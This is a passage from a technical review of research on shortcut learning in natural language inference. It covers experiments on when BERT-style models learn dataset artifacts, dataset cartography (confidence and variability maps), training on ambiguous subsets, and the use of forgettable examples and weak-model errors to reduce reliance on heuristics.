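They divided MNLI's training set into a "shortcut" half with high scores and a "hard" half with low ones, then trained the model on one half and then the other, in both orders. They measured validation accuracy five times per half during the first epoch. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose and the loss fell during that half, but accuracy dropped and the loss rose during the hard half. They infer that the model also learns the shortcut examples first in ordinary training, where the order is random.

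The published figures imply that $v$ hardly affected the division, which removes most of the apparent circularity in the argument. The concern is that $v$ is high for examples on which the model settled early, and examples chosen for early learning will be learned early. But $v$ lies between 0 and 1, so an example with $u = 1$ always scores at least as high as one with $u = 0$, and $u$ is 1 for 51.3% of MNLI. The shortcut half must therefore consist almost entirely of examples with $u = 1$, and $v$ only decides which 1.3% of the dataset moves to the other half. The division is still based on the high-LMI words, for which there was no baseline. The two halves may also differ in sentence length or label mix, and either could affect how fast a model learns from them.

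A bigger problem is that Du and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed for the first epoch, when they took all ten measurements, so that the untrained network on top would not disturb them. The measurements therefore show how quickly a small new network learns to use BERT's existing features. That might resemble the start of ordinary fine-tuning, in which all the weights change from the first step, but we can't tell from this experiment. The freezing also affects $v$, because $v$ compares attributions from before and after BERT changed.

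The drop in accuracy during the hard half has another likely cause. A network that is no longer trained on one kind of example tends to get worse at it, whether or not shortcuts are involved. Du and colleagues' own comparison of training methods provides evidence of this. One method put the examples in a fixed order, starting with those that a deliberately simple model found easiest, and it lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0% on MNLI and from 85.1% to 81.2% on FEVER. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a similar loss. Further training on artifact-free data alone cut a model's accuracy on the original validation set from 89.4% to 84.1%. When each epoch also included a fresh sample of the original data, accuracy was 88.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from forgetting the original data once training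 no longer included it, and the same may well have happened in the second half of Du and colleagues' epoch.

### The quotation mark and the two scores

Du and colleagues also created an artificial shortcut by putting a form of double quotation mark that is rare in MNLI before the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples. They trained DistilBERT on this altered data and tested it on MNLI's hard set, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, with the mark added to every pair. The model scored 100% on entailment and 0% on the other two labels. On ordinary validation data without the mark, it scored 82.0%, about the same as a model trained on unaltered MNLI.

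The planted digits caused an equally complete failure early in training, but this one lasted to the end, probably because the quotation mark had almost no counterexamples. It nearly always indicated entailment, while the digits indicated the wrong label in at least 10% of cases, so training did little to discourage the model from relying on the mark. The result doesn't show when the model learned this association. It also can't show that high LMI is what leads a model to rely on a feature, because the mark was both frequent and an almost perfect predictor.

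The two scores had a practical use. Du and colleagues trained a second model to be less confident on examples with a high shortcut score, by giving it softened versions of the first model's predictions. They then repeated this with each half of the score alone, and with the scores shuffled among the examples. These are BERT's accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Training | MNLI | Hard set | HANS |
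|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| $u$ only (high-LMI words) | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| $v$ only (early similarity) | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| Both | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |
| Shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |

More than half of the gain on HANS remains when the scores are shuffled, so much of it seems to come from lower confidence in general. The hard set is more informative because shuffled scores made the model worse there, while either real score made it a little better. The early-similarity score therefore captures something about the examples that is relevant to artifacts in the hypothesis. But it improved accuracy by only about one point, and using both scores added roughly another half point.

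### Later measurements of natural artifacts

A cleaner test would choose the examples using counts in the data rather than a trained model, train all of BERT on shuffled data, and measure often during the first epoch. Later studies each meet some of these conditions.

Du, Yan and colleagues worked mainly with LCQMC, a set of 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions labelled for whether they mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of its occurrences were in pairs with the same label. About 41% of the training pairs contain such a word. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models with these pairs first, with them last, and in random order. In all three models, the training loss fell faster than in random order while the model was training on the biased pairs, and more slowly while it was training on the others.

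They also used LIME, which removes words from an input and records how the prediction changes, to measure how much biased words influenced predictions. Biased words were among the four most influential about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, well above the rate for randomly chosen words. The pairs in these sets have only about ten words, so chance alone would already give around 40%.

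The evidence on timing is less convincing. A word that occurs three times counts as biased if all three pairs have the same label, and with LCQMC's mix of labels, about 27% of such words meet this criterion by chance. A model can't learn much from a word that appears three times in an epoch, so these words can't explain a rapid fall in loss during the first epoch. The loss may instead fall quickly because the biased pairs are easier or have a more uneven mix of labels. Du, Yan and colleagues also found only 202 biased words in MNLI, which appear in 993 training examples. MNLI's artifacts are mostly common words with a moderate link to a label, which LMI finds but a strict threshold misses.

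Negation is the best example. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) divided MNLI pairs into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contains a negation word. In their training set, 11,158 contradictions have one, compared with 1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral pairs. So 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, and the other 3,513 are counterexamples. They fine-tuned all of BERT in the ordinary way for ten epochs, after which its accuracy on the worst group was 67.5%.

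They then tested how much of this weakness came from BERT's features and how much from how its last layer used them. For each epoch, they retrained only the last layer, on held-out data in which all six groups were the same size. This raised the final worst-group accuracy to 72.6%. Accuracy after retraining was close to its best within five epochs and then stayed about level, so BERT's features held the information needed to do somewhat better on the worst group fairly early, and further epochs added little. However, Izmailov and colleagues measured only once per epoch, or about every 13,000 steps, and could have missed faster changes, since a planted digit can come to dominate a model's predictions in fewer than 10,000 steps.

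Dhayalkar also measured once per epoch, but the method is otherwise a good replacement for the similarity score because it traces attributions to the input words and uses the same held-out examples every time. Tu and colleagues studied the word-overlap heuristic and found that the loss on counterexamples falls more slowly than the average loss during ordinary fine-tuning.

The best evidence about the first few thousand examples still comes from Utama and colleagues, who trained models on small samples of MNLI and found a gap in accuracy between pairs that a simple heuristic solves and the rest. Izmailov and colleagues' groups would allow a more direct test, because their validation data contain 1,410 negation counterexamples. That is enough to measure accuracy every few hundred steps during the first epoch and see whether BERT starts by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction.

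## Dataset cartography: easy, ambiguous and hard examples

The experiments so far all begin with a feature chosen in advance, such as a planted digit or the word "not". Dataset cartography doesn't need such a feature, because it tracks how a model does on every training example from epoch to epoch and groups the examples by these records. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Dataset Cartography* and found that training on a well-chosen third of a dataset can give better out-of-distribution accuracy than training on all of it. The coordinates of their maps leave out the order of changes across epochs, so the maps don't directly show what a model learns early and late.

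### Drawing the map

Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on four datasets, for five or six epochs each. Three were SNLI, MNLI and QNLI. The fourth was WinoGrande, about 40,000 sentences with a blank, where the model has to decide which of two people or things the blank refers to. After each epoch they saved the probability that the model gave to each training example's correct label. ("Correct" here means the label in the dataset, which can be wrong.) With $p_e$ for this probability after epoch $e$, and $E$ epochs in total, an example's confidence and variability are

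$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \mu)^2}.$$

A third measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the correct label got the highest probability. The data map is a scatter plot of all the examples, with variability on the horizontal axis, confidence on the vertical axis and correctness as the colour. Here are four invented examples over five epochs:

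| | Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at once | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5/5 | easy-to-learn |
| Learned late | 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 2/5 | ambiguous |
| Back and forth | 0.85, 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 2/5 | ambiguous |
| Not learned | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0/5 | hard-to-learn |

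(The correctness column assumes that another label got more than 0.40 whenever the correct one got 0.40.)

The great majority of SNLI's examples are easy-to-learn. One pairs a girl examining a rock with two men writing a speech, which is plainly a contradiction. In a typical hard-to-learn example, pedestrians are walking down a street, and the hypothesis "The pedestrians are outside" is wrongly labeled "contradiction". In one ambiguous example, a mother is feeding two babies, and the hypothesis that she is giving her children carrots is labeled "contradiction", although "neutral" would fit better.

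On all four maps the points form a curve that bulges to the right at middling confidence. This is partly arithmetic. A probability is never smaller than its own square, so the mean of the squares can't exceed $\mu$, and therefore

$$\sigma^2 \le \mu(1-\mu).$$

Variability can reach 0.5 when confidence is 0.5, but it can't exceed 0.20 when confidence is 0.96 or 0.04. An example that the model almost always gets right, or almost always gets wrong, therefore has to be near the left edge of the map, where variability is low.

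### Late learning and wavering look the same

The two ambiguous rows in the table contain the same five numbers in a different order. The mean, standard deviation and correctness don't depend on order, so the two examples have the same position and colour on the map. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe ambiguous examples as ones on which the model is indecisive. That fits the example that goes back and forth, but not the late-learned one, whose label the model gives a probability of 0.95 by the fifth epoch. The difference matters when choosing how long to train, because stopping after the second epoch would end training before the model had learned the late-learned example at all, whereas the model does no better on the other example at the end than it did in the middle.

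The region an example falls in also depends on when training stops. After two epochs, the late-learned example has a confidence of 0.08 and a variability of 0.03, so it counts as hard-to-learn. After five, it is ambiguous. If the model assigned the correct label a probability of 0.99 in each of five more epochs, the example's confidence would rise to 0.73 and its variability would stay at 0.37. In *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, Adila and Kang (2021) saw some of this movement on MNLI when they compared RoBERTa's maps after two and eight epochs. Examples that contradict the word-overlap heuristic either stayed in the hard-to-learn region or moved towards the ambiguous one. They judged this by eye from a sample of the points, and they call the study preliminary.

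The best evidence on how many ambiguous examples are simply learned late comes from Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*. They separated the tenth of MNLI's training examples with the lowest confidence from the rest, and followed the median probability of the correct label in each group. With the base-sized versions of DeBERTaV3 and ELECTRA, two successors to BERT, the median for the rest was already high after the first epoch, while the median for the lowest tenth rose gradually over the following epochs. This suggests that high variability in capable models comes largely from late learning. But a median over some 39,000 examples can rise smoothly even if the probabilities for many of them go up and down, so this doesn't settle whether late learning explains the variability of any single example.

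Two much weaker models, TinyBERT and the small version of ELECTRA, behaved differently. The lowest tenth stayed near zero throughout, while the ordinary examples rose gradually. A weak model's ambiguous region therefore contains many examples that a stronger model learns in its first epoch.

Researchers have also tried to keep the information that the map discards. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, trained a small network to recognise mislabelled examples from the raw sequence of training records, and it did so better than earlier methods based on hand-made summaries. Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025), in *SOI Matters*, instead sorted examples into six categories by their history over ten epochs:

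- always correct
- wrong at first, then correct for good, starting in epoch 5 or earlier (early-learned)
- the same, but starting after epoch 5 (late-learned)
- forgotten once and relearned
- forgotten at least twice, with some relearning in between
- wrong from some point on and never relearned

This scheme separates the two ambiguous rows in the table. The model learns one of them for good, and forgets the other twice.

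Vassef and colleagues mapped Persian requests that a model had to sort by intent. Late-learned examples were spread over the hard-to-learn and ambiguous regions, and early-learned ones over the ambiguous and easy regions. Examples that the model had forgotten and relearned appeared in every region, but most often in the ambiguous one, which therefore contained all three kinds. By their description, however, the map's vertical axis shows the average of the highest probability the model gave to any label, rather than the average probability it gave to the correct label. An example that the model got confidently wrong every time would then be near the top, so positions on this map don't correspond exactly to positions on the original maps.

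Variability can also be low for an example that most people would call ambiguous. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, point out that if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 after every epoch, the variability is zero. They propose averaging $p_e(1-p_e)$ over the epochs instead. This average equals $\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2$, the amount by which squared variability falls below the upper limit derived above, and it is largest for the example stuck at 0.5. Like variability, it doesn't depend on the order of the epochs, so it is no better at separating late learning from wavering.

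### Training on a third of the data

Swayamdipta and colleagues used their maps to choose training data. From each training set, they took the third with the highest variability, the third with the lowest confidence, and a random third, and trained a new copy of RoBERTa on each subset alone. Each cell in the table gives in-distribution accuracy, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Training set | All data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
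|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.7 / 86.0 | 73.3 / 85.6 | 77.9 / 87.2 | 78.7 / 87.6 |
| SNLI | 92.0 / 61.8 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 92.2 / 63.5 |
| MNLI | 90.2 / 65.0 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 90.1 / 66.9 |
| QNLI | 93.7 / 81.7 | 92.7 / 78.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

The out-of-distribution test for WinoGrande was WSC, an older set of questions of the same type. WSC is easier than WinoGrande's own test set because the latter was filtered to remove questions that simple classifiers can predict. For SNLI and MNLI, the out-of-distribution test was NLI Diagnostics, a hand-made set of sentence pairs covering many linguistic phenomena. For QNLI, it was Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to the passages.

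Training on the ambiguous third gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy on every dataset. In-distribution accuracy fell by only one point on WinoGrande, and by 0.1 points on MNLI's familiar genres and 0.8 on its unfamiliar ones. It didn't fall on SNLI or QNLI. The easiest examples were the least useful. A model trained on the third of WinoGrande with the highest confidence scored 69.4% in distribution and 83.9% out of distribution, both lower than a model trained on a random third.

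The gains over training on all the data are 1.6 to 2.2 points, and some of the tests are small. WSC has 424 questions, so its gain is about seven questions. NLI Diagnostics has 1,105 pairs, so the gains there are about 20 pairs. The SNLI and MNLI figures are also the best of three runs, not averages. The QNLI result is the most reliable because it is an average over three runs on 5,324 test pairs. Still, scores rose in all four comparisons, and the advantage over training on a random third of the data is larger, at 2.0 to 5.6 points.

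The hard-to-learn third did nearly as well as the ambiguous third in some cases, probably because the two share many examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues selected the hard-to-learn third by confidence alone, so it includes examples the model learns late as well as ones it never learns. The overlap can be large. When Du, Gatt and Nguyen put the more variable half of MNLI in one group and the less confident half in another, 46.65% of the examples were in neither group for the base-sized DeBERTaV3. Because each group was half the dataset, another 46.65% must have been in both, which is 93% of each group. The overlap between thirds may well be smaller.

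The benefit of ambiguous examples may not come mainly from those the model switches between getting right and wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues also selected a third of WinoGrande by how often the model forgot an example after getting it right. Training on this third gave 84.8% on WSC, slightly less than training on a random third. If the switching examples were the main source of the benefit, this selection should have done better. But this is a single result on a small test, and some versions of the forgetting count also rank examples the model never learned at the top.

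### Why a model needs some easy examples

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous WinoGrande examples fails when the subset is too small. Training worked with the most ambiguous 25% or more. With 17% or less, RoBERTa scored no better than chance, even when they restarted training with different random seeds. Random subsets of the same sizes also gave lower accuracy as they shrank, but training on them failed completely only at 1%, so the amount of data can't have been the only problem.

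They then replaced a tenth of the 17% subset, roughly 700 questions, with easy-to-learn ones. Training succeeded, and in-distribution accuracy was higher than with a random subset of the same size, though that accuracy began to fall again when too many questions were replaced. Out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on WSC, followed a similar curve but never rose above that of the random subset, so at this size the ambiguous examples no longer had their advantage there.

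Swayamdipta and colleagues don't explain the failure. Perhaps the examples that a model normally fits late pull its weights in conflicting directions at the start, and the model needs a few hundred simple examples before it can learn from the late ones. If so, the model needs early learning even where that also teaches it a heuristic, and deleting everything the model learns early isn't a good way to remove the heuristic.

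In a small replication, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) found a similar failure with a much larger subset. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa, on thirds of SNLI. Accuracy on SNLI's own test set was 88.9% with the ambiguous third, 87.9% with a random third and 89.8% with all the data. With the hard-to-learn third it was only 58.6%, whereas RoBERTa-large had reached 91.8% with its own hard-to-learn third. DistilRoBERTa scored 57% on the hard examples it was training on, so it seems to have been unable to fit them.

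Adding easy examples didn't solve this problem. A mixture of equal parts easy and hard examples gave 60.0%, while equal parts easy and ambiguous gave 88.1%. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that mislabelled examples are part of the cause. Their study doesn't test the main claim about ambiguous examples, because the SNLI development and test sets they call out-of-distribution come from the same source as the training data.

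### Low confidence and wrong labels

To test whether low confidence can reveal labelling errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples. They chose only easy-to-learn examples because those probably had correct labels to begin with. After retraining, the flipped examples had much lower confidence than before, and some had higher variability. A simple classifier using confidence alone separated flipped examples from unaltered ones perfectly, with an F1 score of 100%, compared with 70% using variability alone.

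The researchers then ran the confidence classifier on the original datasets, where it flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 in SNLI. Two of them relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones. The researchers report sampling 50 flagged examples from each dataset, but if the classifier flagged only 31 in WinoGrande, the 67% is based on at most 31 examples.

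A flagged example is therefore quite likely to be faulty, but the method misses many faulty ones. If 4% of SNLI's roughly 534,000 unflagged examples are faulty, it misses about 21,000 and catches about 11,000. The 4% comes from a sample of 50, so this is a rough estimate. The same calculation for WinoGrande gives around 5,000 unflagged faulty examples.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared confidence with human agreement on SNLI's development set, where each pair has labels from several annotators. Agreement was high for high-confidence examples and often low for low-confidence ones. Variability added little information about agreement once they knew an example's confidence.

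Low confidence can come from rare labels as well as wrong ones. In *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024) built a Romanian inference dataset with automatic labels. Most examples of its two rarest classes, which make up less than 7% of the training set, were hard-to-learn. Poesina and colleagues suspect wrong labels, but a model that has seen few examples of a class would give it low probabilities anyway. Correctly labeled exceptions to a heuristic can also have low confidence. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports that the examples its deliberately weak model got confidently wrong were in the hard-to-learn region.

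Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, removed low-confidence examples from three Russian datasets, cutting each by 9% to 14%. This never improved on training with all the data, although it should have helped if the low-confidence examples were mostly errors. F1 fell from 0.935 to 0.926 on emotions and from 0.664 to 0.644 on whether a sentence is acceptable Russian, and stayed at 0.644 on entailment. In the acceptability data, 94% of the removed examples came from the rarer "unacceptable" class.

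Removing the same number of examples at random gave worse results each time, by 0.002 on emotions, 0.014 on acceptability and 0.059 on entailment. But each figure comes from a single run, and the entailment test set has only about 290 pairs. Losing a random 11% of the training data shouldn't normally lower F1 by six points, so much of the largest difference may be due to chance. Swayamdipta and colleagues had also found in preliminary tests that removing suspected errors from WinoGrande made little difference.

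### How stable the coordinates are

Using a data map assumes that another run would produce a similar one. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained five models on WinoGrande with different random seeds, and the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. At 0.75, one run's coordinates account for about 56% of the variance in another's, which is enough to keep the broad regions stable, but an example near a border can easily fall in a different region in another run. They also found that variability from a shortened run correlated highly with variability from a full one, so examples can keep roughly the same rank while their coordinates shift with the number of epochs.

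Maps from different models have a similar general shape, but the same example can fall in different regions. Du, Gatt and Nguyen compared the most ambiguous third of MNLI across different sizes of DeBERTaV3. Models of two different sizes shared almost as many of these examples as two runs of the same size did. Seedat and colleagues, however, argue that variability reflects the model's sensitivity to its own changing weights more than the properties of the data. Their alternative measure was more consistent across models on four medical datasets, though these contained tables of patient data rather than text.

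### Later tests of the selection result

The strongest replication had mixed results. In *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), the latter one of the original authors, repeated the selection with DeBERTa-large on six datasets. Compared with training on all the data, training on the ambiguous third raised out-of-distribution accuracy in six of eight tests, typically by one or two points. But it lowered in-distribution accuracy on five of the six datasets, including by 4.3 points on Adversarial NLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models, and by 3.3 on WinoGrande. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 63.8%, not far above what a model would get by always answering yes. BoolQ has only about 9,400 training questions, so this may be the same breakdown that occurred with small ambiguous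 subsets of WinoGrande.

Sar-Shalom and Schwartz got better results by keeping all the data and including the most variable quarter three times. With the same number of training steps, this beat ordinary training in all 14 tests, by an average of 0.35 points in distribution and 0.95 out of distribution. They also measured variability across five copies of the model, each trained for one epoch with the examples in a different order, instead of across five epochs of one model. They recorded each copy's probabilities during its epoch, so an example's score depends partly on how much the model had learned before reaching it. High variability by this measure presumably marks what a model learns in the first epoch rather than the third or fourth.

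Du, Gatt and Nguyen trained DeBERTaV3-large on MNLI and used the three rounds of Adversarial NLI as the out-of-distribution test. They varied the model that drew the map:

| Training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 91.2 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| Ambiguous third, own map | 90.9 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Ambiguous third, BERT-large's map | 89.4 | 62.0 | 48.6 | 44.7 |
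| Ambiguous third, ELECTRA-small's map | 90.8 | 50.7 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
| Ambiguous third, TinyBERT's map | 89.3 | 42.5 | 34.4 | 33.6 |

DeBERTaV3 did no better with examples chosen using its own map, as in the original method, than with all the data. BERT-large's map gave gains of two to three and a half points, but the two weakest models' maps gave much worse results. This fits Du, Gatt and Nguyen's finding that weak models' ambiguous regions consist largely of examples that stronger models find easy. The choice of examples changed accuracy on the first round by almost 20 points but MNLI accuracy by no more than two, so in-distribution accuracy would not have shown which third of the data was better.

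Models trained on an ambiguous third of the data often did better with fewer steps than with more, and their training could stop after less than a third of the steps that worked best for the full dataset. Stopping early didn't help the model trained on all of MNLI. Its accuracy on the three rounds fell by 0.7 to 1.8 points, about as much as results vary between runs.

The ranking of the subsets can change for models without pre-training. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch to translate sentences into database queries or logical formulas, and tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. On the database task, CFQ, training on the hard-to-learn third gave about 35% to 37% accuracy, depending on how they measured confidence. The ambiguous third gave only 18% to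 24%, well below a random third (34%). On the logic task, the hard-to-learn third gave 45% to 54%, better than even the full dataset (43%). A computer program generated both datasets, so their hard-to-learn regions shouldn't contain the labelling errors that people make. This may be partly why the hard examples were so useful, though the lack of pre-training could matter as much.

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had several open language models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, write training sets for sentiment, emotion and grammar tasks, then mapped the sets using RoBERTa's training dynamics. Most of the sentiment and emotion sets were easier to learn than the human-written originals. Asking the language models for ambiguous examples made no consistent difference.

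When Lago and colleagues trained on thirds of the machine-written data, the third with the highest correctness was the most reliable choice, especially out of distribution. Thirds made up of difficult examples generally did worse, the reverse of the 2020 result. In data that no human has checked, many of the examples a model fails to learn may be mislabeled.

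## Whether the late-learned examples are the counterexamples

A data map records how training went for each example but gives no reason for it. A model might learn an example late, or never, for at least four reasons:

- The example breaks a heuristic. *Learning from others' mistakes* gives an MNLI pair in which Jon "stood in silence" and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The label is entailment, but a model that treats "didn't" as a sign of contradiction gets it wrong.
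- Its label is wrong. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, found an SNLI pair in which a woman is laughing, the hypothesis is that she is not laughing, and the label is entailment.
- It is difficult in its own right. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, show a pair about a baseball player born in March 1989. To reject the hypothesis "He is in his forties", a model has to work out his age.
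- Its pattern is rare. Another of Ethayarajh and colleagues' pairs depends on knowing that table tennis and ping pong are the same game, which few other pairs are likely to teach.

The reason these examples are learned late affects how long to train. Extra epochs give the model a chance to correct its rule if the examples are mostly counterexamples, but teach it mistakes if they are mostly mislabeled. The reasons can also overlap, since counterexamples to a reliable heuristic are rare almost by definition.

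### Examples that a model forgets

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, tracked individual training examples in image classifiers. They counted a forgetting event each time the model got an example wrong after getting it right the previous time, and called an example unforgettable if the model learned it and never got it wrong again. When they changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the most forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and no image with a changed label was unforgettable. So a model may forget an example often just because its label is wrong.

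Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used the idea to look for counterexamples without choosing a heuristic first. They called an example forgettable if a model forgot it at least once or never learned it. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on only the forgettable examples for three more, at a lower learning rate. To identify these examples, they used either BERT itself or one of two much weaker models: a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and a small LSTM.

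| Source of the extra training examples | Number | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Random choice | 63,390 | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| Forgettable for the bag-of-words model | 63,390 | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Forgettable for the LSTM | 46,740 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Forgettable for BERT | 17,748 | 83.0 | 68.9 |

The random set shows that extra training alone does little to improve performance on HANS. BERT's own forgettable examples helped, but less than the weaker models' did. BERT's set was smaller, but size doesn't explain the difference, because a sample of the bag-of-words model's examples cut to the same size still worked significantly better.

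A likely reason is that a weak model fails on many examples only because its heuristics give the wrong answer, and BERT can learn from those. The examples that BERT itself forgets or never learns probably include more wrong labels and more pairs that are too hard for it. Results from training BERT from the start on only forgettable examples support this. Trained on its own forgettable examples, BERT reached 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% for a random set of the same size. Trained on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, it reached 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS, slightly better on HANS than with a random set (51.8%).

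Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also measured word overlap in the forgettable examples, dividing the number of words the two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both. In MNLI as a whole, overlap averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs. Among the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, the averages are 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for other pairs, and among BERT's, both are 0.26. Forgettable pairs that aren't entailments therefore do have unusually high overlap.

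The results for negation are different. In MNLI, 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs have one of six negative words in the hypothesis. Among the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. Forgettable contradictions are therefore about a third as likely as contradictions overall to fit the negation heuristic, but the other forgettable pairs are only slightly more likely than usual to be counterexamples to it.

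The definition also misses some late-learned examples. If a model first gets an example right in the last epoch, the example isn't forgettable, because the model had no time to forget it. Any example that the model still gets wrong at the end is forgettable, so the bag-of-words model must have got at least 84% of its training examples right by the end. It got only 64% of new examples right, so it had presumably memorised many training examples that its rules couldn't solve, and these may include counterexamples.

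Some of the gain on HANS also comes from a shift in the decision threshold rather than better understanding. Before the extra training, BERT could already tell many HANS entailments from non-entailments, but only with a very high probability threshold for answering "entailment". The extra training moved the best threshold to about 0.5. On MNLI's high-overlap development pairs, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.1% for entailments and rose only from 85.5% to 86.9% for the rest, so much of the change may come from the model answering "entailment" less often in general. A random set with the same mix of labels as the forgettable examples would have been a better control.

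Forgettable examples mainly counter the heuristics of the model that forgot them. Training on the examples a bag-of-words model forgot raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, though labeling every pair a non-paraphrase would give about 70%. It didn't help on MNLI's hard set, where hypothesis-only classifiers fail. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used the examples forgotten by an LSTM that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on that set rose from 76.5% to 78.0%.

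### What a weak model gets confidently wrong

*Learning from others' mistakes* comes closest to a count of counterexamples among hard examples. Its weak model was TinyBERT, which scored 67% on MNLI. The researchers took the 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with the most confidence and sorted them by hand:

| TinyBERT's wrong answer | Share of the 1,000 | Of which with the heuristic's feature |
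|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation in the hypothesis) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (high word overlap) |
| Neutral | 3% | – |

The percentages in the last column are also shares of the 1,000 examples. So 86% of these examples are nominal counterexamples, meaning they have the surface feature of a known heuristic but a label that contradicts it.

The evidence for negation is strong. About 93% of the examples that TinyBERT misclassified as contradictions contain a negation word, while Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, using a somewhat different word list, found negation words in only 10.4% of MNLI's non-contradictions. The overlap figure is harder to judge because "high" overlap meant five or more shared words, which many pairs of long sentences would have by chance, and there is no comparable figure for the whole dataset.

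The 86% figure also isn't representative of hard examples in general. The 1,000 examples are 0.25% of MNLI, and a model is most confidently wrong where a simple rule strongly favors the wrong label. The hard-to-learn region of TinyBERT's data map also contains many examples on which the model was uncertain rather than confidently wrong.

The researchers also didn't count how many labels were wrong. The label on one of their own examples is doubtful. The premise is a question about what explains the logical inconsistencies in a book, the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them, and the label is entailment. TinyBERT predicted contradiction, which isn't obviously a worse answer.

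They then used TinyBERT's errors to train BERT. During training, they added the two models' scores for each label,

$$e_j = w_j + m_j,$$

where $w_j$ is TinyBERT's fixed score for label $j$ and $m_j$ is BERT's, and computed the loss from the sum. Where TinyBERT is confidently right, the loss is already small and BERT learns little. Where TinyBERT is confidently wrong, BERT has to outweigh it. Tested alone afterwards, BERT scored 56.4% on the HANS counterexamples, up from 26.7% with ordinary training, and 81.1% on the consistent examples, down from 98.1%.

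The method failed when a stronger model replaced TinyBERT. With a BERT of 41 million parameters, about ten times as many as TinyBERT, the main model scored 97% on the HANS counterexamples but 3% on the consistent examples and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. The stronger model already solved most of the ordinary examples, so the main model learned mostly from the remaining ones and ended up applying the reverse of the heuristic. As with forgettable examples, a weak model's errors were more useful than a stronger model's.

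### Wrong labels that look like counterexamples

Counting surface features can't separate counterexamples from labelling errors, because both have the feature without the label that usually goes with it. The woman who "is not laughing" would count as a counterexample to the negation heuristic. Snijders and colleagues show an SNLI pair in which the premise describes a skier on the edge of a ramp and the hypothesis is "The skier was on the edge of the ramp". The pair is labelled neutral, so it would count as a counterexample to the word-overlap heuristic. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) includes an MNLI pair labelled entailment in which one sentence reports that no promising treatments exist and the other that effective ones do, "not just treatments that hold promise".

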